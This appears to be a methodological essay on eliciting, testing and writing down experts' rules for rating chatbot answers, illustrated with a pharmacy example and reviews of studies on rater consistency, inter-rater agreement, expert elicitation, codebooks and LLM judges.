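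The comparison framework came from Wang and colleagues, who developed it through interview-based task analysis with four experienced teachers. Two of the teachers rewrote novices' replies and met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to respond and why. The other two checked the result. The framework has three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

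In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second study, 456 people with no experience tutoring mathematics each read one kind of guidance or none and replied to five mistakes. The researchers compared these replies with the expert teachers' replies, but only on usefulness and caring.

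| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Inferred from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Inferred from conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with guidance inferred freely from the conversations than with the interview framework. The same kind of guidance narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the framework did. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices who read the inferred guidance scored about as well as the experts. However, the novice study used only one text of each kind, so its result may partly reflect how well those texts were written.

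### Better guidance, or a better description of the experts?

Most of the advantage was in how caring the replies were. When GPT-4o wrote them, the inferred guidance raised scores for caring by 0.45 points compared with the interview framework, and scores for usefulness by 0.17, which was not quite significant. When novices wrote them, it raised scores for caring by 0.82 points and made no significant difference to usefulness.

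Under the inferred guidance, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort, while in the interview framework "encourage the student" is only one possible strategy. About 60% of the replies from novices who had the inferred guidance opened with phrases like "Great job" or "Good try". Opening with praise is easy to teach and easy for a scorer to notice, but it may have little to do with expertise. In the cookie example, the novice and the teacher both praised the attempt, but only the teacher helped the child correct it.

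GPT-4o had inferred the guidance, written the replies in the first study and scored them all, so its own biases could have shaped the result. Among several checks, the researchers had a different company's model, Grok 4 Fast, score the replies again, and its scores largely confirmed the findings. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 of the replies. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness, which is probably the quality that matters most to a child who is stuck. Because these 40 replies ranged from novices' to experts', the tutors could agree with GPT-4o about the general order without agreeing about a difference of a quarter of a point.

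The expert teachers' scores are a reason for caution. GPT-4o scored their replies only 0.04 points higher than those it wrote without guidance. When Wang and colleagues had people judge replies to the same kind of mistake, the experts had the highest overall score, 1.02, against 0.51 for unguided GPT-4. The studies used different models and slightly different definitions of usefulness, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that GPT-4o underrated something people saw in the teachers' replies.

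Using these scores to judge whether the guidance describes the experts has a more basic problem. If the guidance described them perfectly and GPT-4o followed it perfectly, GPT-4o would reply as the experts do and get the same score. Instead, its replies scored 0.68 points higher than theirs. The guidance may well be good advice, but the extra points must come from something other than an accurate description of what these teachers do.

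Some of the guidance may not have come from the teachers. When the researchers repeated the first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the inferred guidance again did better than the interview framework. But guidance that these models wrote without reading any conversations did not score significantly lower than the inferred guidance. The models may have relied on information from their training about what good tutoring is supposed to look like, or about what scores well with a language model.

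Another check gives better evidence that GPT-4o learned something from the conversations. The guidance it inferred did no better overall than general advice from a college's web page on correcting students, but on usefulness it beat that page by 0.40 points and another university's tips by 0.60. Replies also became better and more consistent when GPT-4o had more than a few conversations to learn from. The researchers take this to mean that it was learning the experts' decisions and not just copying their style, but more examples would also make a style easier to copy.

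The paper's title also claims more than the comparison can support. The interview framework lists the decisions a teacher has to make but doesn't explain when to choose one option over another. That choice mattered a great deal in Wang and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the strategy and intention an expert had chosen for each conversation, and 0.26 with randomly chosen ones. The comparison therefore shows only that GPT-4o's guidance scored better than one summary of interviews with four teachers. Asking those teachers when they would give a hint and when they would simplify the question might have produced a stronger framework.

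A more direct test would measure how well each text predicts what the experts do. The teachers in Wang and colleagues' study recorded the strategy they chose for every mistake. A researcher could give a model either the inferred guidance or an interview-based account, show it mistakes not used to write either one, and count how often it predicted the teachers' strategies. A prediction of praise would count as correct only if the teachers had chosen praise.

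The tutoring data have one advantage over the pharmacist's 50 sample answers because each excerpt includes a novice's reply that the expert decided to replace. The developer can get the same kind of data by asking the pharmacist to correct a chatbot's answers instead of writing her own. If the chatbot recommends codeine in six answers and she deletes it every time, the developer no longer has to guess whether she had just never needed to recommend it. The developer can then ask her what was wrong with it in each case, since the six deletions could have six different reasons.

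## Checking that there is a stable, shared rule

Suppose the pharmacist says she made all six deletions because a chatbot shouldn't suggest codeine to someone it can't see. The developer now has a candidate rule, but only one person has stated it, on one occasion. Before adding it to a guideline, the developer needs to know whether this pharmacist would apply it again next month and whether her colleagues would apply it too.

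A pattern in someone's judgments can arise without a shared rule. The person may have chosen carelessly, decided on the spot based on whatever they happened to notice, or followed a personal habit. Experts may also hold different views, as pharmacists might about codeine.

| What lies behind the ratings | The same rater sees the case again | Other raters see the case | The case is reworded, or the answers swap places |
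|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Her choice often changes | They disagree in no clear pattern | Her choice changes about as often as on an exact repeat |
| A judgment made up on the spot | Her choice changes if something else catches her eye | They may agree if the same thing catches everyone's eye | Her choice often changes with the wording or order |
| One rater's habit | She chooses the same answer | Most choose differently | She chooses the same answer |
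| Real disagreement | She chooses the same answer | They divide into groups | Each group keeps to its choice |
| A shared rule | She chooses the same answer | They agree | They still agree |

### Asking the same rater again

The simplest check is to show raters some cases twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, while choosing at random would give about 50%. Agreement was 59% when they had first called an answer only slightly better, and 74% for the other comparisons. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer is therefore an easy way to find judgments that may not last.

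*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, so that each person sees 15 to 20 repeats. This adds little work but gives only a rough estimate. If a rater makes the same choice on 15 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for her consistency runs from 51% to 91%. Random repeats may also include no questions about codeine, so the developer should deliberately repeat cases to which the candidate rule applies.

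Rewording a case shows whether a rater responds to its meaning. For example, "I've taken ibuprofen most days this month" could become "I've needed ibuprofen more days than not for the past four weeks". If the rater follows the rule about frequent painkiller use, her choice should stay the same. The new version must not add or remove anything relevant, such as how much the person takes. Swapping the positions of the two answers is even easier and would show whether a rater tends to pick the one on the left.

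### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings used in training don't express settled preferences. They draw on survey research going back to political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random between interviews. He concluded that these people had answered without having a real opinion. Other research suggests that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In both cases, a reward model would learn effects of the question's circumstances as if they were human values.

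Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, one annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, another annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

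These examples don't show how common the problem is. The researchers examined 44 exact repeats in PRISM and attributed 57% of them to people having no preference, but they had selected only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. PRISM's ratings also come from conversations, so the same greeting may have followed different earlier exchanges. In a broader count of 136 inconsistent pairs, more than half involved answers that weren't identical, and a rater may have had good reason to score those differently.

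Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more inconsistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did. If these annotators really are inconsistent, averaging everyone's ratings wouldn't cancel out the effect. But for this comparison, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones could also score as inconsistent.

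The best reply is Jenke and King's *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026). In 53 surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between. On average, 23% changed their answer. Jenke and King still reject the idea that these people had no preferences, because decades of surveys have found systematic patterns that random answers couldn't produce. They think much of the inconsistency comes from randomness in how people decide, even when they know which option they prefer.

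Their formula shows why a changed answer is weak evidence that someone has no preference. If a person chooses one option with probability *p* each time, independently, the probability that two answers differ is

$$2p(1-p)$$

This equals 23% when *p* is about 0.87, so everyone could have a strong preference and still produce the observed rate. But the rate would be the same if 46% of people flipped coins and the rest never changed their minds. Asking each person four times would help distinguish the two cases, because about 8% of people would split their answers two and two in the first case, compared with 17% in the second.

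Jenke and King's evidence for their own explanation is less convincing. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Forty-five percent didn't choose A for all four. Some may have been choosing randomly, but others may have deliberately spread their votes, which isn't the same as wavering about a single case.

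The two sides partly agree. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and Jenke and King accept that everyone lacks preferences about some things. A developer shouldn't give up on a rule because raters sometimes break it, but she should look at many cases before adopting it. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found that averaging many survey questions on the same issue removes much of the error in individual answers. Similarly, a developer can learn much more about a rater's policy from 30 choices about codeine than from one.

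She should also give raters time to think. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in one of Jenke and King's experiments, about half the participants changed their answer when they had two seconds to respond, but only 26% did when they had six.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose two pharmacists each check 100 chatbot answers and record whether the answer needed to ask about other medicines but didn't.

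| | Second pharmacist: yes | Second pharmacist: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First pharmacist: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, but would have agreed on many of these even if their judgments were unrelated. The chance that both say yes is 0.30 × 0.25, and the chance that both say no is 0.70 × 0.75, which makes 0.60 in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

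$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.63$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every case gets the same label. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero. The ratings contained almost no information about whether the two would recognise the same exceptions. For a rare rule like the one about codeine, the developer should include enough cases that break it and report the full table of both annotators' labels alongside kappa.

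Raters can disagree with each other even when each one is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two chatbot answers were. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their rating never moved by more than one point. But agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.37 for overall similarity, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form alone. They may have had steady but different ideas of what makes two answers similar overall.

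Lauderdale and his co-authors separate these possibilities in political surveys by dividing the variation in people's opinions into a part that their other opinions predict, a part that is personal but stable, and a part that changes when the survey is repeated. A developer can make a similar comparison. If raters agree with their own earlier choices 90% of the time but with each other only 70% of the time, much of the disagreement between raters is probably stable.

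Only an interview is likely to show whether raters who disagree understand the task in the same way. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean reassuring, and both could pass every consistency check. The interviewer can show each of them a case they disagreed on and ask what would change their rating. If a rater has contradicted herself, the interviewer can show her both choices and ask whether she noticed something different the second time or would now stand by one of them.

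High agreement can also be misleading. Two raters may agree because they both prefer longer answers, or because they share an assumption from the same training course. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. They present this as a possibility to check for, but it is a good reason to repeat some cases on different days and with people outside the original team.

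### Vague criteria and overlapping categories

Even when raters understand their instructions, the criteria themselves may be the problem. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether a criterion is too vague or several clear criteria apply at once. The study used sentences from business documents that might persuade a buyer. Experts had to assign each sentence to one category: performance, user experience, obligation and safety, or no persuasive value. The three persuasive categories were based on nine yes-or-no criteria.

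Five language models applied every criterion to 4,699 sentences. For each criterion, the researchers looked only at sentences where at least one model had answered yes. Otherwise, a rare criterion would look reliable simply because the models agreed that it usually didn't apply. The researchers then counted the sentences on which the models split three to two.

For the criterion "mandatory requirement", 38% of these sentences produced a near-tie and only 20% a unanimous yes. The criterion didn't make clear enough what kind of necessity counted. For "perceived quality", 23% produced a near-tie and 45% a unanimous yes. Of the sentences with any persuasive value, 45% fell into at least two categories. A sentence saying that a product is faster and feels intuitive is about both performance and user experience, so people can agree on what it says and still label it differently.

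A vague criterion needs a clearer definition or better examples, while overlapping categories need a rule about which one takes priority, or an option to choose both. The pharmacy developer could ask raters to judge safety and clarity separately before choosing an answer. If they disagree about which answer is safer, she needs to define "safer". If they agree that one answer is safer and the other clearer but still choose different answers, she needs to know which quality matters more.

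The human evidence for the method is limited. Five experts labelled 389 of the sentences, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.28. Individual experts gave the same label as before on 71–90% of repeats. The experts disagreed with each other most often over whether to label a sentence performance or user experience, which was also the pair that overlapped most in the models' answers. But there were only three pairs of persuasive categories, so this match would happen a third of the time by chance. The experts also never applied the nine criteria, so the study doesn't show that people find the same ones vague.

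Rewriting criteria can also reduce near-ties in one criterion while increasing them in another. The experts split "reputation and recognition" into a narrow criterion about awards and certificates and a broad one about positive impressions, which also absorbed "perceived quality". The narrow criterion had near-ties 29% of the time, down from 34% for the original, but it applied to fewer than 2% of sentences. The broad one had near-ties 32% of the time, compared with 23% for "perceived quality" alone. Criteria can shift as people grade more outputs, so the developer should repeat the check after each revision.

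### Combining experts' estimates

Engineers and scientists have long used structured methods to combine expert opinions when they need a number that nobody has measured. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. A facilitator then shows them a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts may revise their own answers over several rounds.

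The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss the differences, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. Each expert then answers again privately, and the facilitator combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

In a Delphi exercise, people may move towards the group's answer without having learned anything, so agreement in a late round is weaker evidence of a shared rule than agreement in the first. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which uses a rival method, describes Delphi as "forcing agreement". That is too harsh as a general description, because a Delphi exercise can stop once answers settle, even if they still differ.

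The rival method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal calibration question has an answer that is unknown now but will be known later. Experts give a median and a range for each quantity. The range usually runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the true value should fall inside it 90% of the time.

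The model scores an expert's calibration, which is how well the true values fit her stated probabilities, and her informativeness, which is how narrow her ranges are. Suppose two pharmacists answer ten questions about percentages, such as what percentage of last year's ibuprofen customers also bought a cold remedy. For simplicity, each gives the same three percentiles for every question.

| | First pharmacist | Second pharmacist |
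|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 10, 30, 60 | 25, 30, 35 |
| True values below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration, *C* | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness, *I* | 0.41 | 1.77 |
| Weight, proportional to *C* × *I* | 99% | 1% |

The two scores are

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right), \qquad I = \sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

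where *N* is the number of questions and $s_i$ is the share of true values in each of the four intervals. The expected shares $p_i$ are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and $r_i$ is the share of the scale from 0 to 100 that each interval covers. *C* is a p-value: roughly, the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The second pharmacist's ranges are much narrower, but six of the ten true values fall outside them, so she gets almost no weight.

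Weights will look good if researchers test them on the same questions they used to set them. *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, a reply to two critics of the method's use in forecasting sea-level rise, answers this objection with a study by Eggstaff and colleagues. They set the weights for 62 expert panels using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The commentary presents the results as clear support for performance weights over equal ones.

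This is better evidence than a test on the original questions, but it isn't conclusive. The comparison used the model's own measures of calibration and informativeness, which favours weights designed to improve them. The test questions were also calibration questions, so we can't tell from them how well the weights work on questions with no known answer, which are the ones people use the method for. The commentary's authors had also used the classical model themselves.

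### From quantities to rules

The procedure for collecting estimates carries over to rules better than the scoring does. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, experts discussed what the questions meant and reworded several before giving confidential estimates. Pharmacists could do the same with a draft rule. They would agree on what "most days" means, judge 20 cases privately, discuss the ones they disagreed on, and judge again privately. The first judgments should stay on record because a senior colleague may persuade the others without a good reason.

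*Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model* describes ways to check a model when no independent data exist. One is to compare the model's conclusions with the known results of particular cases. A developer can likewise apply a draft rule to cases on which every pharmacist agrees and see whether it gives their verdict.

Weighting experts by performance mostly doesn't work here, because researchers can't later look up whether a chatbot should ever suggest codeine. They could score pharmacists on questions about doses and side effects, but knowing the most about those gives a pharmacist no special authority over how much risk a patient may take. The developer could instead ask each pharmacist to predict how many colleagues would reject an answer. The accuracy of these predictions would show who understands the group's rule best, but using it to weight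 pharmacists would give little weight to a dissenter who misjudged how many people shared her view.

Averaging often works for estimates, but it can also fail, because averaging two rules can drop the condition that makes one of them useful. For example, averaging "never suggest codeine" and "suggest codeine when other painkillers have failed" gives "sometimes suggest codeine", which leaves out the condition that other painkillers have failed.

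Some disagreements about rules, though, come from different estimates of a quantity. If one pharmacist opposes codeine because she thinks many people become dependent on it, and another thinks very few do, Cooke's model can help estimate how many do. If they still disagree after accepting the same figure, the dispute is about how much that risk matters.

### One rule, several rules or none

The developer should adopt a single rule if raters apply it consistently, most of them agree on it, and those who disagree turn out to have missed something. If one rater out of ten keeps rejecting answers that mention brand names, and the others see no reason to, that is probably a habit she can leave out. But she should ask that rater about it first, because the rater may know of a risk the others have overlooked.

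If raters divide into stable groups, she should look for a missing condition before writing separate rules. Hospital pharmacists might accept codeine because they can read a patient's records, while pharmacists in shops reject it because they can't. Both groups could then be following the same rule, which is to suggest codeine only when the adviser can read the patient's records. Under that rule, a chatbot usually shouldn't suggest it. If she finds no such condition, she can keep the groups' ratings apart and write a rule for each, provided that the chatbot can identify which one applies. Pooling the ratings would teach the model the larger group's rule, or a mixture that neither group would accept.

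If individual raters keep changing their minds even with time to think and clear criteria, the developer has no rule to write down. She can leave those pairs out of the training data or record how often people chose each answer. When the choice makes little difference, as with two equally good greetings, she can leave it to the model. A question about codeine may be too important for that, so someone with the authority may have to choose a rule. The guideline should record that rule as a policy decision so that nobody later mistakes it for what the pharmacists already believed.

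## Writing the rules down and testing the written version

Once the pharmacists have agreed on a rule, or someone with the authority has chosen one, the developer has to write it down for people who took no part in the discussion. "Deal with frequent painkiller use first" is clear enough to the rater whose choices led to it, but a new rater would have to guess how often counts as frequent and whether this matters more than answering the question.

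### The parts of a usable criterion

People who write medical guidelines have a similar problem, because doctors often can't put a recommendation into practice as written. *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, a tool for finding such obstacles, rates a recommendation as not ready for use if it doesn't make clear when to act and what to do. Software that checks treatment against guidelines needs the same two details, because it must decide whether a recommendation applies to a patient and whether anyone has carried it out (*Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations*).

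A criterion for rating answers therefore needs a *trigger*, which says when it applies, and a *requirement*, which says what the answer must do. It also needs any exceptions, its priority over other criteria, and an example on each side of its boundary. The table lists these parts for the rule about frequent painkiller use. Much of the content came from the rater's interview, but the pharmacists would have to settle the 15-day limit and the exception together.

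| Part | Written criterion |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The person has a headache and has taken a painkiller on 15 or more of the past 30 days, or says "most days" or something equivalent |
| Requirement | Before suggesting another painkiller, the answer says that taking painkillers this often can cause headaches, and advises her to talk to a doctor or pharmacist first |
| Exception | A doctor has told her to take the painkiller every day. The answer should send her back to that doctor |
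| Priority | Above directness and clarity, but below telling her to get urgent help if she describes an emergency |
| Just passes | "Taking ibuprofen this often can cause headaches, so talk to a pharmacist before you try anything else." |
| Just fails | "Ask your pharmacist before you try anything else." |

The failing example contains the phrase "ask your pharmacist" and the passing one doesn't, so a reader can't mistake the phrase for the rule. The rater said in her interview that she wouldn't prefer an answer that only referred the person to someone else. The examples are otherwise similar. If the passing one were also much longer or kinder, a reader might think that made the difference.

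Boundaries need particular care. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used a program to translate each of 64 dialysis requirements into formal logic five times, then checked whether the translations meant the same thing. Twelve requirements had more than one reading. One pair set different limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, which left the limit at exactly 200 unclear. After clarification, all the translations agreed. That makes the text precise, but the people who wrote it still have to confirm that it means what they intended. The pharmacy developer could ask several people whether the trigger applies to someone who took ibuprofen on ten days and paracetamol on six others. If they disagree, she needs to reword the trigger.

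A judge should also be able to record that a criterion doesn't apply. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, recommends yes-or-no criteria but keeps "not met", "not applicable" and "uncertain" separate. If a judge marks the painkiller criterion "not met" whenever someone asks about a one-off headache, a model trained on those scores will learn to warn everyone about overuse.

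### Giving someone only the text

To test the written version, the developer gives it to an LLM judge or to a person who didn't help write it. The judge or person applies it, without help, to cases the experts have already judged but the developer didn't use when writing the text. If the text contains the experts' rule, the new judgments should match the experts' about as well as the experts match each other.

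Written rules can fail this test even when the people who wrote them agree closely. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook, a set of written labelling rules, for sorting statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or only gives a description. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, but independent coders using the published text reached only about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some questions in discussion without writing down the answers, although the later coders may also have had less practice.

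An LLM judge is convenient for testing written rules because it hasn't heard the discussions behind them. OpenAI has released a model for this kind of work and says it can label content according to any policy a developer writes (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*). The developer should also run the judge without the written rules, as when testing inferred principles. Nagl reports such a comparison for GPT-5 grading German law exams. Providing a sample solution and grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so the developer needs to test the judge she will use.

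Agreement can also rise while people or models ignore the rule. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) compared how models implemented a technical specification with how they behaved without it. Where the specification settled a decision, it never measurably increased agreement. For example, the models chose the same error codes with or without it. After one revision, the models disagreed less because they more often ignored the same rule.

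The developer should therefore report results separately for cases that meet the trigger. Suppose she has 200 held-out pairs, and 20 of them involve frequent painkiller use. Without the text, the judge matches the experts on 146 of the other 180 pairs and on 4 of these 20. With the text, it still matches them on 146 of the 180, but on 17 of the 20. Overall agreement rises only from 75% to 81.5%, while agreement on the painkiller pairs rises from 20% to 85%.

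### Finding out why the judge and the experts differ

The judge and the experts can disagree for reasons other than a flaw in the text. Tai and Li look for recurring errors in one set of documents, review five to ten examples of each, and sort the errors into four categories by cause. The examples here apply those categories to the pharmacy criterion.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
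| The judge misapplied a clear text | It passes an answer that recommends paracetamol first and mentions frequent use afterwards | Improve the prompt or change the judge |
| The text is vague or contradicts itself | It doesn't say whether a cold remedy containing paracetamol counts as a painkiller | Reword the criterion |
| The expert's judgment is wrong or inconsistent | She passed an answer that never mentions frequent use | Show her the case again |
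| Nobody has decided the question | The person takes sleeping tablets every night | Ask the pharmacists whether to extend the rule |

Tai and Li reword the text only for the second cause, and only if the same problem appears in most of the examples they review. They then test the new wording on documents they haven't used. They tried this on the summit codebook and on one for reports of political violence in Pakistan, and the targeted errors became less common in both. Some of the improvements depended on which model applied the codebook.

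They also replace category names with codes such as "L001" to test whether a model relies on the names. This would be worth trying on a rubric too, because a judge given the heading "Safety" may apply its own idea of safety and largely ignore the definition below it.

Disagreement between models can help locate gaps in the written rules. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs used an early codebook to label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. Experts labelled some of the cases on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons, and an LLM used the labels and explanations to revise the codebook. With the revised version, LLMs matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook the experts had spent six months revising themselves. When the experts instead answered general questions about the rules without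 seeing any cases, the best result was 60.5%.

This fits the earlier evidence that experts explain particular cases better than general rules. The experts who gave the reasons already knew the task well, so it doesn't show that a few hours can replace six months of work. Models can also agree on a wrong reading, so a developer should check some of the cases where they agree.

### Why a list of criteria is not yet a decision rule

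Even if every criterion in a rubric is clear, a judge may not be able to tell which of two answers is better when the criteria favor different ones. In the rater's interview, the first answer recommended paracetamol and the second dealt with the frequent use of ibuprofen. Suppose the judge has a rubric that favors answers that respond directly, are clear, and deal with frequent use first. The first answer does better on directness and clarity, and the second on frequent use.

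| How the judge combines the criteria | Preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Counts how many criteria favour each answer | First, by two to one |
| Follows the most important criterion that applies, which is frequent use | Second |
| Gives frequent use three points and the others one each | Second, by three to two |
| Reads the list and decides for itself | Depends on the judge |

All four methods are consistent with the list, but only some produce the rater's choice. The priority line in the written criterion resolves this by ranking frequent use above directness and clarity.

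Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how often this choice of method matters, using principles that language models had extracted from three preference datasets. In one method, an LLM judge read the whole list of principles and chose between two answers. In the other, a program counted how many of the principles favoured each answer. Averaged over 18 combinations of dataset and model, the two methods chose the same answer 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

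After Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones, agreement between the LLM judge and counting rose to 78%. The judge matched people's choices 65.5% of the time, up from 64.5% with the original principles, and counting matched them 64.6% of the time, up from 60.7%. The judge had probably been filling gaps in the original list with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy reflected those preferences rather than the principles.

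Models also apply individual principles differently. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. The same model agreed with itself 81% of the time when rerun, so random variation between runs explains some of the disagreement between models, but not all of it.

Adding an order of priority doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one version, a program followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate on the training data. With the original principles, it matched people 60.1% of the time, no better than counting. But a ranking by accuracy isn't the experts' own order of priority, which the study didn't test. Such a ranking also can't include priorities that hold only under certain conditions, such as putting frequent use above directness when someone takes painkillers most days.

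Longer documents have the same difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three LLMs OpenAI's full specification of how its models should behave and asked them to judge whether answers complied. Any two agreed about 70% of the time. Some disagreements came from different readings of the wording, and the specification also contained conflicting principles. But the researchers wrote the test requests to force difficult trade-offs, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

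Adding up points can also hide a serious mistake. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge used an exam committee's criteria to grade three legal judgments written by models. The LLM gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37. Nagl recommends defining such errors and their effect on the grade in advance, although nobody has tested whether this would have caught the Polish failures. The pharmacy rubric could fail any answer that tells someone to take two products containing paracetamol together, however well it does otherwise.

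### Criteria from a crowd

People who write criteria separately often contradict one another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each person up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

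One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion told the model to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another told it to include relevant Islamic context. The full version of the dataset keeps both and combines all the criteria into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \bar r_j\, n_j^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

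Here *S* is the set of criteria the answer satisfies, $\bar r_j$ is the average rating of criterion *j*, and $n_j$ is the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same rating from a single person. The formula always produces a score, but it doesn't determine when religious context is relevant. A shorter version of the dataset avoids such conflicts by keeping at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

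Then 982 people, including many of the original participants, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's combined ranking favored it in about three quarters of pairs. Chance would give half on either measure. A crowd's average is easier to predict because individual differences partly cancel out, and no single score could match everyone when people disagree.

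The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. One of the three answers to each prompt was a rewrite made to satisfy the criteria, so the study partly tested whether people like answers that include what others had asked for. On the original answers, the scores matched the crowd's order on only about 60% of pairs, even though the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings. The two sets of answers differed too much to compare directly.

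The short version predicted the new rankings as well as the full one, so a developer may lose little accuracy by cutting a long list to four criteria. She should still keep a record of the criteria she removes. If hospital pharmacists wrote most of them, for instance, the short list may be missing a condition that matters in hospitals.

### Rubrics against comparisons

A developer could also skip the rubric and ask experts which of two answers is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with 51 lawyers and 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make them "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric or compared them in pairs. The researchers then checked which method recovered the intended order of quality.

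| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlations pool many lawyers' judgments, so they make the difference look larger than it is for one lawyer. For each task, lawyers made about 17 comparisons between each pair of quality levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and they are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less, partly because answers of different quality received the same points on a criterion in about three quarters of cases.

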